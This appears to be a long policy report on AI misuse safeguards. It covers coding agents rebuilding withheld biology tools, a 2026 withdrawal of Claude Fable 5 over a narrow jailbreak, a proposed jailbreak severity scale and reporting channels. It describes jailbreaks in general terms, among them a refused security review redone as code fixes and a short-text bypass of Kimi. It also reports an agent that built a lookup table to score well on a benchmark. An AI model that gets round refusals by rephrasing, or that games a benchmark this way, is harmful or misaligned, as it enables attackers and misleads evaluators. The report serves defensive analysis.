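Giving the agents the full paper raised their average on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original training code for 12 hours on the same kind of processor, and it reached 89%. With that much computing time, an agent with the paper did about as well as someone with the code, and an agent with only the abstract came close. An attempt cost an average of $19.22 for ProteinMPNN and $12.73 for the molecule tool. By contrast, it took dozens of academics to rebuild AlphaFold2, a system for predicting protein structures.

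None of the agents convincingly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had made a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a tool that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempts scored 57.9% and 60.0%, but almost all of their structures lacked a common feature of natural proteins. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. The agents may have failed for lack of computing power, since the original code also scored zero after 12 hours on the same processor. Their failure is therefore not good evidence that withholding RFdiffusion3's code would have protected it.

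The two successes also have weaknesses. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, so the agents may have remembered it from pretraining. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts. Memory is a less likely explanation for the closed molecule tool, where the check flagged only three of 24 attempts, but that test was easy. It mainly measured whether the molecules were chemically valid, and every agent scored close to the maximum. Scores above 100% don't mean an agent built a better tool, because the agents were optimising for one measure that the original developers had no reason to maximise.

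The agents also received data that an outsider might lack. They had the training data mentioned in each paper or, for the molecule tool, about a million molecules used in place of a selection that wasn't available. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest controlling access to dangerous data as a further safeguard, since keeping the code private doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do. If a tool depends on rare data about pathogens, restricting that data could be a greater obstacle than withholding the code.

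Safeguards on the agents also provide some protection. The researchers tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. The other closed models didn't refuse, and two of the study's four agents have open weights. One of these, Kimi K3, came close to GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN and slightly surpassed it on average. A developer that relied on agents refusing would have to assume that nobody would use the open-weight ones.

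Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological tools. Biosecurity specialists used to worry that chatbots would help novices and that specialised tools would help experts. An agent that can build a specialised tool for a novice would combine the two risks, although running a tool is still a long way from making something in a laboratory.

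The study didn't test jailbreaks, but many of them would probably be easier for an agent to reconstruct than a protein tool. A prompt needs no training data or 12-hour training run, and the agent can quickly see whether the target model complied. The agent would mainly have trouble finding wording that works and avoiding an account ban, and neither is much of a problem with a downloaded model. A paper that explains a jailbreak fully and withholds only the code or the final prompt may therefore hold back very little. Barton-Cooper's numbered components and MLCommons' unnamed techniques are better protection, because an agent can't easily rebuild a method from a description that leaves out how it works.

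## Claude Fable 5: a closed model withdrawn over one reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, including Claude Fable 5, over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported privately. The researchers had not published their technique, and hardly anyone outside the companies and the government had read their report. Claude Fable 5 was available again within three weeks, with a new safeguard.

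### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had treated this family of models as dangerous from the start. Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and link them into complete attacks, and in April Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government lost trust in the programme as it expanded. Officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

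Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

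It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials. According to CyberScoop, a second researcher's jailbreak claim, probably Pliny's, added to the alarm.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US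 government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Both sides agree that Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and the models stayed online into the evening.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. US export rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models offline and rang Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

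### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and described it on Luta Security's blog. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did fix the code when they simply asked it to. They then turned its output into scripts that test the fixes, working by hand in several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

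Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak. That seems too generous to Anthropic, because Fable 5 refused a direct request and then did much the same work when the researchers rephrased it. This fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, though the jailbreak was narrow.

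A harmlessly worded request can still produce a harmful result. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's code.

Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. These included its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the answers in the report would give an attacker almost no capability that other models don't already provide.

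Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others supported it. Moussouris thought other capable models would respond the same way. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, and the letter named Kimi among the models that could do similar work. Their support is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report.

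The comparison also used a test too easy to show how the strongest model differs from the weakest, since all eight models passed it. Anthropic established that the answers in Amazon's report were available elsewhere. But an attacker using the same technique would not have stopped at Amazon's examples, and Fable 5's greater skill might have mattered on harder code.

### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks argued that Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept Mythos's hacking abilities out of a consumer product. He thought it was hard to call a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. An official told Axios that the administration did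 not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level.

This argument is stronger than the comparison with Kimi suggests. Even when a strong model and a weak one give the same answer, the strong model's failure can be more worrying because of what else its safeguards block. The argument depends on whether someone who can get a repair request past the safeguards is also likely to get help with a full attack. Anthropic thought this was unlikely because testers had found no universal jailbreak. The UK institute's early progress towards one was a reason to be less sure.

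The government may have had more evidence than the Amazon report. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said the order had needed no review by other agencies. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Without the results of those tests, outsiders cannot tell whether officials saw anything worse than Amazon did.

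The White House may have had concerns beyond jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A new classifier on Fable 5 would not address that access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this suspicion in its conversations about the jailbreak.

Critics also thought Anthropic had been careless. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Forrester saw a commercial motive for the launch. In April Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, but Forrester thought a company about to sell shares was never going to hold back its best model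 indefinitely.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked, even though he saw no jailbreak. These positions are compatible because a company can suspend a model for a few days while it investigates a report, then restore it if the problem turns out to be minor.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged Fable 5's safeguards almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. But a strict filter is not necessarily robust. It can block many innocent questions and still let through a dangerous request phrased in ordinary words.

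### Terms of the return

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. According to a US official who spoke to Axios, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made further changes.

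On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to DW. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and to notify them promptly of significant jailbreaks.

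Under these terms, the government accepted a fix for the known technique and a better chance of hearing about the next one, and did not require a model that nobody can jailbreak. That was realistic. But people will almost certainly find other narrow jailbreaks, and Lutnick left Anthropic without a clear rule for which ones would justify another withdrawal.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. It relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Customers use a closed model remotely, and export control experts said the regulations do not cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied.

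### The safety margin and the new classifier

Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests that range from harmless, such as formatting a web page, to harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. Searching for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because both attackers and defenders do it. Anthropic blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

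A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the margin works. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless coding requests average 30 points and harmful requests average 80, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Attackers have a disguise that lowers a harmful request's score by 15 points.

| Classifier blocks scores above | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
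|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 40 | 16% | 0.003% | 0.6% |

Lowering the limit from 60 to 40 cuts the share of disguised requests that get through from nearly a third to under 1%, but at 40 the classifier blocks about one in six harmless requests. The lower limit helps mainly against jailbreaks, because a limit of 60 already catches nearly all undisguised requests.

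Amazon's technique was hard to block because it involved little disguise. An ordinary request to fix code looks harmless and usually is, so a classifier should give it a low score. To block the technique, Anthropic had to extend its restrictions to more everyday programming.

Anthropic did this by training a classifier on the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small share of cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

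That number matters because misuse is presumably rare. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and the classifier catches 99% of these but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 attempts at misuse and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws as Fable 5 and written the same exploit demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's examples may therefore get much the same answer as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent this. The fix makes more sense as a way to keep people from using Fable 5's extra skill on harder code, which was the stronger part of the government's argument.

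The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the behaviour, but the extra false alarms support Moussouris's warning about the burden on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defenders now get a weaker model for routine work and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5. She wants developers to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

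Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the official who spoke to Axios recalled that CAISI was harder to satisfy.

### What the shutdown achieved

Anthropic cut off every user within five hours of receiving the letter and restored Fable 5 with a fix 19 days later. Moonshot AI could not have disabled or fixed the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people had already downloaded.

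A developer can, however, fix a closed model without withdrawing it, by training a new classifier while the model is running and switching it on when ready. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of the order. It is hard to tell whether the shutdown sped up the fix, because engineers and officials were still arguing about what would count as a fix.

The shutdown deprived attackers of little that the Amazon report had shown to be useful. For 19 days they could not use the technique on Fable 5, but they could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7. The shutdown would have protected people much more if the technique had unlocked abilities that only Mythos had. Officials who feared this had some reason to act before they were certain.

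The order also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Some US partners waited two weeks to get it back. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for others, including partners abroad.

SANS, a security training organisation, concluded that the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers. Sophisticated attackers had already combined several models into capable systems, while many defenders relied on one supervised model and were less able to build a replacement. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules. He said that in a demonstration that week, he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware.

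One objection to the defenders' case is that if weaker models can do the same work for attackers, defenders can use them too. Defenders then lost just the work that only Mythos 5 could do, and nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unfound in those weeks.

US export controls also can't withdraw a model that a foreign company has already released to the world. Isaac Harris, who directs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models in the US market that are equally dangerous and have fewer guardrails.

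### From July to the November pause

The government continued to influence releases after the order ended. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the family that includes Sol, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give officials access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. At the July hearing Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow this route, S&P Global reports. This makes the scheme less voluntary than it looks. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all.

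Anthropic and several partners drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, to avoid repeating the same argument over the next report. The company also narrowed one of its safety margins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an August update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than it had at launch. A developer can thus start with a wide margin and narrow it as it learns to separate safe requests from dangerous ones.

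On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" more capable models require, according to the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

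The release pause is separate from a six-week delay in pretraining, though Johnson treats them as one decision. Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January and that its current models remain available.

The release pause is much less disruptive than the June shutdown, because customers don't lose a model they already depend on. For now, Anthropic alone decides whether to pause and when its classifiers are good enough to resume, and its decision doesn't bind competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require developers to assess risks and submit to testing and audits.

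## Rating a jailbreak's severity

Much of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about how bad one jailbreak was, and people had no agreed way to measure that. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic hopes developers and governments will use the scale to discuss risk in the same terms. Software security has had a similar tool for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10.

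Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible attack prompt. A severity scale has to measure how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt and how much harm that prompt would do, and the proof doesn't address either.

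### Four axes and five levels

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
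| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

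Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns the skill needed to use language models. A jailbreak would score high on gain and low on ease if an experienced prompter needed days to reproduce it but the model then wrote first-rate exploits. Unreliable output lowers the gain, because if only some of the answers work and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still has to supply that judgment.

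The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. As a hypothetical example, if the factor were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 (5³) times as serious as a low one.

On a scale like this, adding scores is roughly the same as multiplying risks, just as adding exponents multiplies powers. Multiplying makes sense here because if twice as many attackers can obtain a technique, the expected harm roughly doubles, whatever the technique unlocks.

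If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is broad, easy to use and public. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports one of Anthropic's CJS-0 examples, a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks is rated CJS-4.

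Assessors can raise the computed level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced a critical new flaw in widely used software, because it is more dangerous in combination with other unresolved findings, or because no fix is likely soon. Whether a fix is likely soon is also one of Maple and colleagues' five criteria for publication.

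### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that many programs used. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's machines, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different times.

A jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability would be rated severe in December 2021, because Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it then and the jailbreak would give an attacker a new capability. Today every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw, so the same output adds nothing. Because the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

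A rating therefore needs a date, because a new assessment against newer tools can give a lower score. The floor only prevents assessors from lowering a score by argument. For Log4Shell, the danger has fallen along with the rating, since the scanners that made the jailbreak redundant also help defenders find and remove the flaw.

### One technique before and after publication

Suppose a researcher spends months finding a way to make a closed model write working exploits for several kinds of flaw. The researcher reports the method to the developer and otherwise keeps it secret, but then publishes it before there is a fix.

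| Axis | While secret | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High |
| Breadth | Moderate | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High |
| Discoverability | Zero | Full marks |

Publishing a jailbreak adds the full points for discoverability to its total, which could move it to a higher level even though the technique and the model haven't changed. Publication can only raise the computed rating, so a developer can keep the rating down by persuading the finder not to publish.

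The scale doesn't settle whether publication does more harm than good, because it measures what attackers gain from publication but has no axis for what defenders gain, such as a faster fix. If publication sped up the fix for a jailbreak, as it did for software flaws, it would raise the jailbreak's rating even while shortening the time the jailbreak remained usable.

The rule for secret techniques also seems too generous. A technique can get zero for discoverability because it takes months to find or because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. But other people can still search for a confidential technique, and expert testers have found some universal jailbreaks within hours. Those shouldn't get the same score as jailbreaks that take months to find. According to Mitchell, the scale has a middle step for techniques that standard testing would uncover, and it would make sense to use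 that step for jailbreaks experts can find quickly, whether or not the reporter keeps them confidential.

### What open-weight models do to the score

The spread of capable open-weight models lowers jailbreak severity ratings. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, and some of these, such as Kimi K2.7, have open weights. As such models improve, a given jailbreak of a closed model gives attackers less that they can't get elsewhere. Once it gives them nothing extra, publishing the technique no longer affects its rating.

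A lower rating doesn't always mean less harm. Suppose ten criminal groups have a jailbreak of a closed model, and it is the only way to produce a certain kind of exploit. A company then releases an open-weight model that can produce the same kind of exploit, and 1,000 groups download it. The jailbreak's rating falls to zero, but the number of groups that can produce the exploit rises about a hundredfold.

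The scale rates how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, which is the right measure for deciding whether to fix that jailbreak or withdraw the model. Taking the closed model offline wouldn't stop the 1,000 groups. But an official who followed only the ratings would see jailbreaks becoming less serious and miss that attackers were becoming more capable, so governments would also need to track what attackers can do with the tools already available.

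The baseline is harder to define when the available tool has its own safeguards. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they added the same short text to each request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. Almost any harmful output from a new jailbreak looks like a gain if assessors compare it with Kimi's ordinary answers, but only output beyond Kimi's ability counts if they compare it with what Kimi produces after its safeguards are bypassed.

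The bypassed model is the more realistic comparison, since attackers will use it that way. But assessors presumably have to leave out the technique they are rating and compare it with everything else. Otherwise, every published jailbreak could be rated as adding nothing, because a jailbroken closed model also becomes an available tool once its jailbreak is public. Anthropic evidently doesn't intend this, because its CJS-4 example is a public prompt.

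### Disagreement about the baseline

Even with clear rules, people can disagree about what an attacker gains, and their different descriptions of the same answers can both be true. Anthropic said the technique in Amazon's report gave access only to routine defensive work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, said the technique had apparently allowed researchers to extract information useful for conducting cyberattacks.

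This disagreement about capability gain could by itself decide the jailbreak's CJS rating, even if assessors differ only slightly. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. If the gain gets even the lowest positive score, the other three axes also count. The technique was narrow, so its breadth score would be low, but its general method was public knowledge by July, so its discoverability was probably high.

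The zero rule is still useful because, without it, a jailbreak that makes a model repeat a well-known tutorial could score high just for being popular. A less abrupt rule might cap the final rating according to the gain, so that a very small gain could never produce a high rating. That would conflict with Anthropic's wish to let assessors raise a score for a particular reason, but they could still do so openly and say why.

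### Developers as their own graders

Anthropic reviews the potential cyber jailbreaks that researchers submit for Fable 5, so it judges the severity of failures in its own safeguards and has an obvious interest in a low rating. The floor offers limited protection because it applies only after someone has scored the axes. A developer can still choose the comparison models and decide whether an answer would have helped an expert.

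Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring systems, as some do. The article suggests moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so the project isn't wholly independent of the developers.

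Developers have some justification for making the first assessment, because they can inspect the classifiers and usage records and may have to respond within hours. Anthropic helped outsiders check its claim about Amazon's report by naming the models it had compared, but nobody can repeat such a comparison without the researchers' prompts and code. Independent grading of a secret jailbreak therefore depends on the developer agreeing to share these privately with another grader.

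*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the third-party testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking. Cost is easier to compare between companies than capability gain, but it only measures how hard a model is to jailbreak. A cheap jailbreak of a weak model may be less dangerous than an expensive jailbreak of a strong one.

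### Deployment, exploitation and biology

Security teams have learned from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to be careful with severity scores. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based federal patching rules with a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances.

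The four CJS axes similarly leave out how the model is deployed. According to the article, jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an AI agent that controls a company's production systems, even if the technique is identical. This is a fair objection for a business assessing its own risk, but it matters less in a case like Fable 5, where officials feared that attackers would use the model against somebody else.

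The scoring method also has no axis for evidence of actual attacks, although Anthropic's plans for responding to jailbreaks do include it. The company says that for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Anthropic acknowledges that any scoring method will be imperfect, but thinks an approximate common language is still useful. That seems right, provided nobody assumes that a given level automatically requires action.

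The scale covers only cyber misuse. A universal jailbreak that unlocks help with both hacking and biological weapons would get a rating only for the hacking help, even if the biological help were more dangerous. Extending the scale to biology would be difficult because assessors can't test a laboratory procedure as quickly as an exploit.

### Rival scores and developments since July

The bug-bounty company 0DIN has a different scale, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Its score runs from 0 to 10:

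10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*D*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique works on, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of tested subjects, and *D* reflects how dangerous the output is. All four run from 0 to 1.

Suppose 0DIN tests a technique on 31 models from five vendors. It works only on Fable 5, but it works on every subject and produces the most dangerous output. The score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.005 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.5. If the technique works on all 31 models, it scores 10. The formula doesn't account for what attackers can already do, so the score wouldn't fall if an open-weight model matched Fable 5's capabilities. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that works only on one exceptionally capable model could be more serious than one that works on all 31.

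0DIN's approach avoids arguments about the baseline, but it can give a high score to a technique that adds little to existing tools. The CJS scale is better suited to deciding whether a closed model should stay online. 0DIN's count of affected vendors is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how many companies to warn.

*CyberDualEval* (November 2026), a study of security requests that can serve attack or defence, tested a narrower score, whose four levels estimate how much work remains between a model's answer and a real attack. The researchers gave two AI models demonstrations of software flaws with different scores and asked them to develop working exploits. The scores correlated with how readily the demonstrations could become weapons. The CJS axes need a similar test, preferably with assessors from different organisations independently rating the same jailbreaks.

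Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had also proposed a shared, CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A common industry scale would reduce the risk that each developer and regulator uses a different one, but the Forum's members would still be rating failures of their own products.

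## Reporting channels, non-disclosure agreements and a proposed clearinghouse

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some jailbreaks, on condition that the finder keeps them confidential. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting software flaws. CERT/CC can pass a single report of a software flaw to every affected vendor, but there is no established equivalent for jailbreaks.

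### Where each developer takes reports

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, it made a successor to that bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). People can apply at any time, but they must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

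Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a model with Anthropic's current classifiers, along with a set of harmful questions to try on it. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric and has sole discretion over whether they reveal enough to earn a reward.

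OpenAI pays more for the worst software flaws than for a universal biological jailbreak. Its top payout of $172,000, which includes bonuses, applies only to exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The basic reward for other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000, so a universal biological jailbreak can still earn more than the majority of serious software flaws.

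People outside these private programmes have fewer options. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an outsider hijacking a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty but provides an email address for reporting them.

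In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also had a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, with no stated requirement to join the bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to developers. Their claim seems too strong for Anthropic if the form is still available, although the page included no promise of a reply or legal protection.

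Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that help with hacking. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic launched a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform that handles bug reports for many companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme doesn't pay researchers, but anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected developers.

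| Where to report | What it covers | Reward | Who can use it | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Findings are under an NDA |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | No jailbreak details without consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Findings, at an agreed time |
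| Google's feedback tools | Individual answers | None | Users | No special terms known |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with its models | None | Anyone | No special terms known |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's programmes to outside pressure, saying that after the Fable 5 shutdown the company badly needed to show it handled cyber reports well. Anthropic could also have a safety reason for being stricter about biology, where a leaked answer may stay dangerous long after the jailbreak is fixed. That would justify keeping the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a finder can't describe the problem in general terms.

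Google's feedback tools are a poor substitute for a reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but got no acknowledgement. Users could also fill in a form about illegal content, which came with a warning that Google might not act. Neither tool let them explain the technique behind the answer, which engineers would need to know to fix the problem.

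SpaceXAI tells people to email problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Grok 4.5's later resistance to the prompt may mean the company acted on the report, but someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing back can't tell whether to wait or warn others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Meta excludes jailbreaks too, and they don't mention another way to report them.

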